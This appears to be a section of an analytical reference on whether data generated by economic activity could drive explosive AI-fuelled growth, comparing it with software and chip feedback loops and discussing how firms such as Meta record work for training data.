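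If the fully automated economy started out growing 30% a year, the explosion would take only 17 years. But at that rate output would double every 2.3 years even without new data, so data would be speeding up a transformation that automation had already caused. The 167 years also exclude the time needed to automate the economy.

### Less data, and data that ages

In the model, every unit of output becomes a unit of training data. This is implausible if taken literally, but the result still holds if only a small share of output becomes data, as long as that share stays constant. The formula for the time to the explosion uses only the growth rate of the data stock, so the size of the share doesn't change the predicted time if the initial growth rate is the same.

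A capture rate that falls as the economy grows delays the explosion. If 10% more output brought only about 5% more new data, the explosion in the simplified case would take about 320 years instead of 167. If the yearly flow of data did not grow at all, there would be no explosion at a finite date, though the growth rate would still rise slowly. After a hundred years, capital would be growing by 4.0% a year, compared with 7.5% when data keeps pace with output.

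Some tasks may produce no useful data until people create it on purpose. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to create training material for work that AI cannot yet do. They regard this as an initial problem that human labelling, better recording of work and AI that learns from video could solve. After that, they expect ordinary production to supply the data, as it already does for self-driving cars. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta would record its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

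They show how to include the starting problem by subtracting a fixed hurdle from f × D^η, so that capital can't do the task at all until it has enough data. When η is 0.2, doubling the hurdle means that capital needs 32 times as much data. Because of such differences, capital could become able to do some tasks decades after others, even if the same feedback loop eventually reached them all.

The model also lets every producer use everyone else's data for free, so firms ignore the future benefit of their own output to others. Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ is below the threshold, a planner would initially move more capital to the tasks with the least data, giving up some output to collect data there.

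Farboodi and colleagues defend their assumption that data do not age by arguing that tasks in their model are fixed, so an AI system that has learned to do one can always do it. Even if tasks did change, ageing data would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Suppose the data and capital stocks each gain 10% a year from new output, and η is again 0.2. Without losses, the simplified economy explodes after 50 years. If both stocks lose 5% a year, it explodes after about 69 years.

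If data and capital both lose 10% or more, neither begins to grow and there is no explosion. This cannot happen in the original model, where data is permanent and capital therefore always becomes productive enough to grow eventually. When data ages, whether growth explodes depends on where the economy starts.

Even data that lasted only a year could support explosive growth. The stock of data would then equal one year's output, so output would be proportional to K^(1/(1−η)), or K^1.25 when η is 0.2. Each doubling of capital would therefore more than double output, though capital would grow only if investment exceeded the losses from wear.

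### Tasks that stay with people

Farboodi and colleagues call the assumption of identical tasks "largely cosmetic" for the explosion in output, though they accept that it affects how much work becomes automated. They also consider identical tasks without spillovers a pessimistic case, because easier substitution or shared data would raise growth. But even in the version with unequal tasks, f never falls below a positive minimum, so enough data can make capital productive at any task.

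The result changes if people must do some tasks, for example because the law requires an adjuster to approve each claim. Suppose these tasks are a share h of the total, and σ is below 1, so other tasks are poor substitutes for them. Even with infinite capital, output can't exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce if they did every task. With 5% of tasks reserved for people and σ at 0.5, the limit is 400 times that amount. If producers need all tasks in fixed proportions, the limit falls to 20 times.

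These limits rule out explosive growth but still allow output to rise enormously. They also depend on how society responds, since a legislature can change a rule about who approves claims, and customers may give up a service that becomes very expensive compared with everything else.

New tasks could have a similar effect. People have an advantage in work for which no data exists, but doing that work creates the data to automate it later. People could keep a share of the work indefinitely if new tasks appear quickly and resemble nothing already automated, but if spillovers are strong, AI systems might take over new tasks almost as soon as they appear. Farboodi and colleagues sketch both outcomes but do not work out how either would affect explosive growth.

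Natural resources are another possible limit. Trammell and Korinek point out that a fixed resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth however many machines the economy had. They think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and this share isn't noticeably rising.

### A ceiling on productivity

The most important assumption is that capital's productivity can rise forever. Farboodi and colleagues start from scaling laws, in which a model's error falls as a power of the amount of data, and then assume that productivity is one divided by the error, perhaps raised to some power. They call this assumption "substantial". It implies that cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% could make a machine ten times as productive, and that cutting them to 0.01% could multiply its productivity by ten again.

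For an insurer, this seems far too generous. Suppose each correctly settled claim is worth $1 and each mistake costs $10 to put right. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the value of a hundred claims from about $89 to about $99. Removing the remaining errors would add only about $1 more.

The assumption is more reasonable for long jobs in which one mistake ruins the rest. An AI system that fails on 1% of steps completes about a hundred steps before its first failure, and one that fails on 0.1% completes about a thousand. But the value of longer runs must still level off eventually, unless there are always longer jobs worth doing.

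If productivity has a ceiling, growth is not explosive. Once data has raised productivity, A, to its maximum, a fully automated economy with capital K produces A × K. Households invest a constant share of this, so capital and output grow at a steady percentage rate. Trammell and Korinek describe A in such an economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock of machines grows exponentially if A is fixed, but its growth rate increases if A keeps rising.

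In the simplified case above, suppose productivity could rise to at most twice its initial level. With η at 0.2, reaching that limit would take 32 times the initial stock of data, which the economy would accumulate in 83 years. Data would by then have raised the growth rate of capital from 3% to 6% a year. It would stay at 6% unless something else, such as better hardware, raised it further.

This ceiling is less restrictive than the one Farboodi and Veldkamp find for forecasting, because it limits the growth rate rather than output itself.

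Farboodi and colleagues defend unbounded productivity by arguing that automation depends on the cost of doing a task with capital. They say this cost would also fall towards zero if productivity stayed fixed while capital became more abundant and cheaper to rent. This is a good reason to expect machines to take over more tasks, but it does not support Proposition 7, because the proof requires D^η to keep rising. Abundant capital with fixed productivity gives only exponential growth.

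### Learning from fewer examples

The model also treats the relationship between data and productivity as fixed, although better learning algorithms could change it. Farboodi and colleagues leave algorithms out because they expect better ones to improve AI equally at all tasks, whereas differences in data could explain why AI is better at some tasks than others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on how quickly AI could automate the economy, predicts that AI systems will themselves discover algorithms that learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Firms could then gather the necessary data in a few months.

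Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer between subjects far better than trained models do. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. So an algorithm that AI systems developed inside a data centre might also learn to handle insurance claims or factory repairs. This would weaken the case for the data loop but make rapid automation more likely, because the economy wouldn't need to grow much to supply the data.

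The effect could be large. Trammell and Korinek cite a review which found that the data needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year in areas such as language and vision. In the formula f × D^η, halving the data that AI needs is equivalent to doubling D. If the same trend applied to ordinary work and η were 0.2, capital's productivity would rise by 15% a year. Growth of 3% a year in the stock of data would raise it by only 0.6% a year.

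Trammell and Korinek also describe how economic data could remain essential. Research may depend on information that only real-world activity produces, just as engineers learn from how their machines perform in use. If so, even a vast number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more of this information.

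## The view that the data loop matters less than software and computing power

AI also improves through better algorithms and more computing power, and more capable AI can help supply both. Cunningham and colleagues model these feedback loops and the data loop together, but estimate only the strength of the software loop.

### How the loops fit together

Their model has five stocks that build up over time. One is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose by the same factor. The other stocks are data (D) and computing power for three purposes: training AI systems (T), running experiments (E) and running the AI systems that help with research (K).

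A, T and D determine capability, C. More capable AI raises economic output, Y, and helps researchers find better algorithms. Output adds to the stock of data and pays for more of all three kinds of computing power.

The software loop is the shortest. A better algorithm makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find the next algorithm. A company could run this loop inside a data centre without selling anything, whereas the data loop has to pass through the economy.

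### The three-channel condition

Algorithmic progress keeps speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs, if three channels add up to more than 1:

software + ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + research computing > 1.

Here ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of output with respect to capability, and ε(C,T) and ε(C,D) are the elasticities of capability with respect to the computing power used in training and to data.

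The strength of the software channel is the elasticity of new discoveries to capability, times the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, divided by 1 − φ, where φ is the elasticity of new discoveries to existing efficiency. If φ is −1, a 1% better algorithm makes further improvements 1% harder to find, and the channel is half as strong as when φ is zero. In the research computing channel, output pays for experiments and AI research assistants, which improve the algorithms and so raise capability.

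The strengths can be added because every channel starts and ends with capability. If a 1% gain in capability leads to a further 0.6% gain through software and 0.1% through data, the total further gain is 0.7%.

Data's own term is ε(Y,C) × ε(C,D). The link from output to data is missing from this product because Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, meaning that 1% more output brings 1% more new data. They borrow this assumption from economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which people invest a constant share of income. The assumption suits data that AI companies buy, if they spend a constant share of their revenue on it. For by-product data, it requires a constant capture rate.

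### Why only the software loop has a number

One reason to focus on software is speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The data loop is also slow, because a bigger inflow of data increases a large existing stock only gradually.

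This is a good reason to leave data out of a forecast for the next year or two. But the three-channel condition doesn't depend on how long each loop takes, so a ten-year loop counts as much towards the total as a ten-week one.

The other obstacle is a lack of evidence. The economic channels require five more elasticities, including how strongly output responds to capability and how strongly capability responds to data. Cunningham and colleagues find "minimal existing estimates" of what AI labs spend on data. Such figures would help because, if a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it puts into data improves its models as much as the last dollar it puts into chips. An input's share of the budget then indicates its elasticity relative to the others. This method would partly miss by-product data, because a company that collects it in the course of business may pay almost nothing extra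 for it.

### The 15% threshold

For the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1% because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale based on their benchmark results. Doubling the computing power used for training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

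The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive. A 15% rise in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15%, which adds roughly one more point, so each point produces another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have had to become 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

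Recent practice seems to fall short of that. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a software loop with a strength of about 0.6.

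This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table repeats the calculation three times, changing one assumption each time. The alternative results are this reference's own calculations, but the figures for labour's share of costs and for faster algorithmic progress come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Assumption | Productivity gain per point | Gain needed | Strength of software loop |
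|---|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 9% | 15% | 0.6 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, which is a third of research costs | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |
| The whole gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the employees' estimate is very likely too high, which favours the lower figures, but also that the gain per point is rising, which favours the higher ones. Cunningham and a co-author, Parker Whitfill, called an earlier version of the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

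More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

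The pace of progress can double without a loop strength above 1. A new software loop with a strength of about 0.45 would eventually produce a 1.8-fold speedup from AI alone, because 1/(1 − 0.45) is about 1.8. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with a loop that amplifies the effect of growth in staff and computing power but cannot keep accelerating without that growth.

The strength of the software loop also determines how much a weak data loop matters. Leaving aside the computing channels, suppose the data loop has a strength of 0.1, the illustrative value used earlier. By itself, it would make steady growth in capability 11% faster. Added to a software loop of 0.6, it would raise the multiplier from 2.5 to 3.3, making growth a third faster. If the software loop were already above 1, progress would accelerate with or without the data loop.

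### Chips and robots

In the Forethought research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three loops in a future where AI does all the work of improving AI. They measure each loop by r, the number of times its output doubles when its accumulated input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

For software, they put r at about 1. Their evidence includes estimates of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems and 0.8 for computer chess. For chip technology, the research and design behind better chips, they start from a historical r of about 5. They reduce it to 3 because human thinking is only part of what goes into hardware research, then double it because extra computing power also trains more capable models. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because easy discoveries run out. In the chip production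 loop, robots build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r is at least 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it.

A data loop's r is its strength. The last row of the table gives the range of values that Jones and Tonetti, and Farboodi and colleagues, use in their models. These values are not measurements of present-day AI.

| Loop | r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
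|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% |
| Data from the economy | 0.03 to 0.2 | No estimate |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their percentages very rough and leave out regulation and other deliberate limits. But the gap between data and the other loops is large. A second robot does as much work as the first, while a second batch of data only makes existing AI systems somewhat better.

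They include no loop for data from the economy, and they count synthetic data, which AI systems generate, as software. Chan and colleagues also count it as software. Some of the strength they credit to software may therefore come from synthetic data, which does not depend on a larger economy.

The loops also differ in speed. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two camps, neither of which treats data as the main driver. One, which includes many computer scientists and mathematicians, expects the software loop to produce a rapid acceleration over three to twelve months. The other, which includes many economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. The article also reports signs that the chip loop is already running within AI companies, whose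 computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and revenue four- to fivefold.

### An explosion within six years

In their 2026 paper on automating AI research, Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors at once. Progress in one, such as software, can make research in another, such as chip design, more productive.

Their general condition uses a table of elasticities, which shows how much a 1% increase in each stock raises the additions to every other stock. Growth explodes if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue roughly measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself when its stocks grow in the most self-reinforcing proportions. Two sectors that are too weak to accelerate alone can pass the threshold together if each boosts the other enough.

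In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, researchers automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

The simulation describes what might follow full automation, so it doesn't contradict the estimate that today's software loop is below the threshold. AI was still far from doing all the research in August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that it completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work that month with only high-level human supervision.

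Davidson and colleagues name two channels behind their result: research that helps research in other sectors, and higher output that pays for more research. They do not list data generated by the economy as a channel, but their general condition can accommodate it. Cunningham and colleagues derive the three-channel condition by applying that general condition to their five stocks, which include data.

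By-product data could make little difference on its own within six years. If the economy grew by 3% a year and the capture rate stayed the same, the annual flow of data would be 19% larger after six years, while algorithmic efficiency would be 729 times higher if it kept tripling every year. Data from a growing economy could make a large difference in that time only if growth had already sped up for other reasons, or if a shortage of data were holding everything else back.

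### When data limits the other loops

Elasticities can change as one input becomes scarce relative to the others. If AI needs both good algorithms and plenty of data, a strong software loop eventually makes data the limiting input.

A simple formula, chosen here for illustration, shows the effect:

1/C = 1/(A × T) + 1/D.

Suppose A × T and D both start at 1, so capability is 0.5. If algorithms become ten times as efficient and data stays the same, capability rises to 0.91, only 1.8 times its starting level. If data also grows tenfold, capability rises tenfold.

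The elasticity of capability to algorithms falls from 0.5 to 0.09, while its elasticity to data rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If the software loop started with a strength of 0.6 and the data loop with 0.1, the software loop would weaken to 0.11 and the data loop would strengthen to 0.18. The data loop would then be the stronger one, but their combined strength would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.29. Capability would grow at nearly the same rate as data, however fast algorithms improved. A weak data loop can therefore determine how fast capability grows without being able to accelerate that growth.

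There is some reason to expect such a shortage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress beyond human-level ability, treats a lack of suitable training data as the first bottleneck, because models are growing faster than the supply of new text that could improve them. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord lists training data among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion early. He argues that even with the data AI systems could gather while improving themselves, much would still be missing, especially knowledge that depends on context or is hard to put into words.

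Whether data becomes a bottleneck depends partly on whether better algorithms reduce the need for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data. In the formula above, A would then multiply D as well as T, and better algorithms would relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and more purpose-made training material. If Millidge is right, what looks like a strong software loop has partly been a growing supply of better data. Developers may be able to gain from filtering only once, though AI might help to produce more purpose-made material.

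Economists have not settled how easily research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records from four AI labs for 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave divergent results. A similar estimate for data would be harder still, because little is known about what labs spend on it.

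According to Lorica, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent shortage of data, but mainly for tasks with clear answers. An AI system can practise such tasks and learn from whether it succeeded, without waiting for new data from economic transactions.

Other work may depend more on data from the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that raises output. A shortage of data could hold back only the broad kind. AI systems might then become much better at making training code run faster while a pet insurer's claims system still lacked examples of disputed invoices. Chan and colleagues suggest that progress in biology might also depend on slow and costly real-world feedback. The software loop could then be strong and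 still do little for economic growth until somebody collected the missing data.

That data might arrive faster than economic growth alone would suggest. *From AGI to ASI* describes how conversations with millions or billions of users, with a lot of computing power spent on each answer, could produce training data slightly beyond what a model can already do. The amount of this data depends on how much people use AI. The revenue of leading AI companies, a rough indicator of use, has been tripling each year, while the economy has grown by a few per cent.

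## How much usable training data a larger economy produces

Farboodi and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti, and Cunningham and colleagues all assume that new data rises one for one with output. Even if they are right, faster growth adds data slowly. In a calculation made for this reference, two economies start at the same size, and one grows 3% a year while the other grows 6%. Over ten years, the slower economy produces 11.8 times its starting annual output and the faster one 14.0 times. At a fixed capture rate, the faster economy therefore generates about 18% more by-product data.

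The faster economy generates only 3% more data than the slower one in the first year but 33% more in the tenth, so most of the difference comes late in the decade. The percentage difference is smaller when older data is included. If both economies had already grown by 3% a year for a very long time and kept every record, each would start the decade with a stock equal to about 34 years of data production at the current rate. Doubling the growth rate for ten years would then make the total stock less than 5% larger than it would otherwise have been.

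### Growth compared with the size of training sets

AI training sets have grown far faster than any economy. Epoch AI finds that the datasets used to train language models have grown 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they grow 18% about every seven weeks.

The recent pace looks somewhat slower. Epoch's list of models gives 370 billion datapoints (roughly, words or parts of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. That is a 97-fold increase in just under five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A later entry gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would raise the rate to 3.2-fold a year. But that number may be unreliable, because the entry for a smaller version released the same day is only 23 trillion.

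Economic growth can explain almost none of the growth in training sets. If the world economy grew by 3% a year and this caused all the growth in training sets, the elasticity of data to output would have to be above 30. Developers mostly got more data by collecting text that people had already written.

Public text written by people is a limited source of training data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), after adjusting for quality and the possibility of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The study expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

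Because training sets grow quickly, the width of that interval has only a modest effect on when they would match the stock. A training set that started at Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2026 if it grew 3.7-fold a year, or in the summer of 2027 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. If the stock were 1,000 trillion tokens, the training set would match it only about a year later.

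New writing adds little at these growth rates. If the stock of public text grew by 3% a year, in line with output, it would gain 9 trillion tokens a year, a quarter of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. At 6%, it would gain 18 trillion. The true rate could differ a lot from both, because the amount people publish depends on how many of them are online and what they do there, and only loosely on GDP.

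Public text is also a tiny part of what people communicate. If 8 billion people each speak and write 16,000 words a day, they produce about 130 trillion words, or 170 trillion tokens, daily. At that rate, they would match the usable stock of public text in under two days. Hardly anyone records those words, and much of what people say would teach an AI system nothing new. But the comparison suggests that the amount of activity does not limit the supply of data.

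### Recording more of the same activity

New data is the capture rate multiplied by output, so doubling the capture rate has the same effect as doubling output, but the capture rate can change much faster. The table shows ten years of new data under both growth rates, first with a fixed capture rate and then with one that rises tenfold over the decade, by the same percentage each year. The amounts are multiples of the top left entry.

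| Capture rate | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.18 |
| Rises tenfold | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The share of work that gets recorded can rise tenfold only if it starts low, as it probably does for most work. For example, an insurance adjuster who phones a vet about an odd invoice may record only the amount paid. The insurer's files then omit the question that settled the claim.

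If a company recorded everything its 50,000 office workers typed, and each typed 3,000 words a day for 220 days a year, it would collect 33 billion words, or about 44 billion tokens. That is roughly a tenth of one per cent of Qwen3's training set, so a single firm's records would add little by volume, though they may cover work that public text leaves out. If employers did the same for 50 million workers, they would collect 44 trillion tokens a year, more than the entire set, so records from across an economy could add a great deal.

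The capture rate also has a ceiling, unlike output. If firms went from keeping usable records of 1% of their work to keeping them of 50%, the flow of data would rise as much as in 132 years of 3% economic growth, but they could do this only once. More detailed records, such as video of a repair instead of a written note, would raise the ceiling somewhat. Once firms reached it, the flow could grow only as fast as the economy.

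### What firms record now

Meta has made the clearest attempt to raise the capture rate. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes a tool, the Model Capability Initiative, that Meta began installing on its US-based employees' computers in April. The tool ran on work-related apps and websites, where it logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and one memo told employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

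This is almost purely by-product data, since the employees would have done the same work without the tool. A second memo, by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a later stage in which AI agents would do most of the work while people directed and reviewed it. The agents would learn from the moments when a person felt the need to step in. Like an adjuster's corrections to a claims system, these interventions would become rarer as the agents improved.

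The programme did not last. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. heise's *After protests* reports that Meta also widened the exemptions and planned to summarise activity instead of keeping the exact words people typed. Employees had also complained about how much data and battery power the tool used.

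Summaries protect privacy but are less useful for training. An AI system can't learn how to answer a question about travel expenses from a note that an employee answered one, although such a note may be enough for learning to use menus.

Meta suspended the programme after one of its engineers found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations, and it was still suspended in September. Business Standard reports that Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the data, and that it indicated participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had the technology, the staff and a strong reason to want the records, but it could not keep collecting them for more than a few months. One company's experience doesn't show how fast recording will spread, but it is a reason to doubt that firms will record everything as soon as they can.

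Recording for other purposes is much more common. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that thousands of employers track where their workers are, how much they get done and what they write to each other. One worker in the article, the pharmacist Lannie Duong, saw patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, read their blood work and medical histories, and adjusted their medication. Duong's employer tracked how long the calls and appointments took.

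Records like these would help a manager plan a rota, but an AI system could not learn from them how to adjust a dose. The blood results, the old and new prescriptions and the patient's later health would be far more useful, but they are in medical files separate from the monitoring software. The spread of monitoring is therefore weaker evidence about the supply of training data than one might assume from the number of employers using it.

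Some newer tools monitor the work more directly. Burger King has announced a headset with an AI chatbot that detects when cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you" and when a soda fountain runs low, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). To detect a missing "please", the headset has to process the cashier's speech. If a restaurant chain kept that speech with the order and any complaint that followed, it would have good material for training a system to take orders.

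Machines leave fuller records than people do. A self-driving car's cameras record the whole trip, and a warehouse robot can log whether its gripper closed on the box. The volume of data from such machines rises almost in proportion to miles driven or boxes moved, but the amount of useful data can rise more slowly. Suppose the useful examples are situations that a fleet of cars handles badly, and the fleet meets one every 10,000 miles. If the fleet doubles its mileage and the cars improve enough to halve that rate, it collects twice as much video but the same number of useful examples.

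Some AI companies hope to record office work as thoroughly. Farboodi and colleagues cite a 2025 report in The Information that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", in which AI systems might train on recordings of professionals working on their own devices. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, so it needs a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded.

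### What turns a record into training data

A recording of someone at work is only raw material for training data. Suppose a pet insurer's software logs that an adjuster pressed the tab key twice, typed "240" and pressed enter. Without a picture of the screen, nobody can tell whether the adjuster entered a payment, an excess or an animal's weight. This is presumably one reason Meta's tool took screenshots along with keystrokes.

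With that context, an AI system could learn to imitate the adjuster, mistakes included. To do better, it needs to know how the decision turned out. If the owner appeals and the insurer pays another $100, the system can learn that $240 was too low. If the owner doesn't appeal, the payment may have been right, too high, or too low but not enough for the owner to bother appealing. For some work, the outcome takes years to appear. A lawyer may learn that a contract clause was badly drafted only when the parties go to court, and most contracts are never litigated.

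People can fill part of this gap by labelling records with judgements such as "correct" or "should have asked for the X-ray". Labels cost money even when the records are free. If a senior adjuster earns $60 an hour and needs three minutes per claim, labelling 100,000 claims costs $300,000. The supply of labelled data therefore depends on the insurer's budget as well as the number of claims, and the insurer has to compare the cost of labelling with the price of material that AI companies commission or generate.

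The last requirement is permission from whoever has rights over the record, such as a customer, an employee or another company.

Because a record has to meet all of these requirements, the losses compound. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and has the full context for 60% of them, a known outcome for half of those, labels for 80% of what remains, and permission to use half of the labeled ones. That leaves 12,000 usable examples. Growing the business by 6% would add 720 more, while getting permission from every customer would add 12,000.

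Low percentages like these do not weaken the loop unless they fall as the economy grows.

### Who may use the records

In the United States, employers face few legal limits on recording work. In April 2026, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on the surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that by October, California had passed four laws setting initial limits on automation at work.

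European law is stricter. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that it would probably prohibit what Meta was doing, which would likely breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Italy forbids electronic monitoring of employees' productivity. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

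The same growth in output can therefore produce very different amounts of data depending on where it happens. A thousand new office jobs in Texas might add keystroke records to a training set, while the same jobs in Munich would add almost none. Economists who model the loop with one world economy and one capture rate miss this difference.

Customers' conversations with AI systems raise similar questions of permission, and the bankruptcy of Character.AI has brought some of these questions to court. The company runs chatbots that play characters, and many users told them very private things. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company planned to sell its platform and the private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI selected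 it. It offered $10 million in cash under an agreement that did not restrict how it could use or transfer the data.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors, and that nobody may take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer and chatbot laws require. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added that Character.AI had promised its users not to sell their data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale that involved user data.

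The terms had changed by 2 December, when Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying that the chats move with the platform so that users can keep reading them. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

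The case shows that a stock of data can outlive the business that collected it, though some of it was lost here because accounts registered to minors, about a tenth of the US total, were excluded. Smirks and Pangs bid $32 million, or about $1.70 for each of the remaining 19 million US accounts, and that also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Chats may be worth little as training data, but the bid is weak evidence of their value because a bankrupt seller and a hostile group of attorneys general would depress the price of almost anything.

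Firms keep other records secret even where the law would allow sharing. Suppose ten insurers each hold a tenth of the country's pet claims and train only on their own. If they pooled the claims, each would have ten times as much data, the same increase it would get from 78 years of growth at 3%. Jones and Tonetti's explanation, that firms hoard data for fear of helping competitors, applies especially to records of how a firm does its work. A hedge fund, for example, would give away its main asset if it let others train on its investment process.

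Workplace monitoring data is shared more freely, but the data shared would teach an AI system little about a job. The Associated Press' *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers counted 121 instances in which nine monitoring products sent workers' data to outside companies. Bussewitz writes that such products have shared names, email addresses and other personal details.

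### Whether one for one is the right assumption

The elasticity of data to output has two parts: how much recordable activity rises and how much the capture rate changes when output rises by 1%. The one-for-one assumption sets the first part to 1 and the second to 0.

The first part is probably somewhat below 1, because output can grow when people get better things, not only when they get more of them. If an insurer adds cover for physiotherapy and charges more, some of its growth comes from new claims, which create new records, and some comes from customers paying more for peace of mind, which creates none. If half of an economy's growth came from improvements that create no new records, 1% more output would bring only 0.5% more data at the same capture rate.

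The second part could go either way. More capable AI makes records more valuable, which encourages firms to keep them, and work done by AI agents runs through software that can log every step. But better systems need fewer corrections, and the petition at Meta and the new Californian laws suggest that people may guard their privacy more as recording spreads. None of the sources discussed here measures the net effect.

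Suppose the capture rate responds strongly to growth, with firms raising it by 1% for every 1% rise in output. Data would then rise by 2%, and a data loop with an illustrative strength of 0.1 would double to 0.2. To bring the same loop to the threshold of 1, data would have to rise by 10% for every 1% rise in output. At that pace, firms that started with usable records of 1% of their work would be recording all of it by the time output had grown by two-thirds. After that, data could again grow no faster than activity.

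If recording habits stay the same, it is therefore reasonable to guess that data grows one for one with output, though this may be slightly too high. As a forecast of how much data AI developers will have, the guess could be far too low for a decade or more, because firms could record many times more of what already happens. The larger problem is that it ties data to output alone, when much of the possible increase depends on what employers install, what courts allow and what workers and customers accept. Meta, for example, could restart its programme during a recession and collect more data than it did in a boom.

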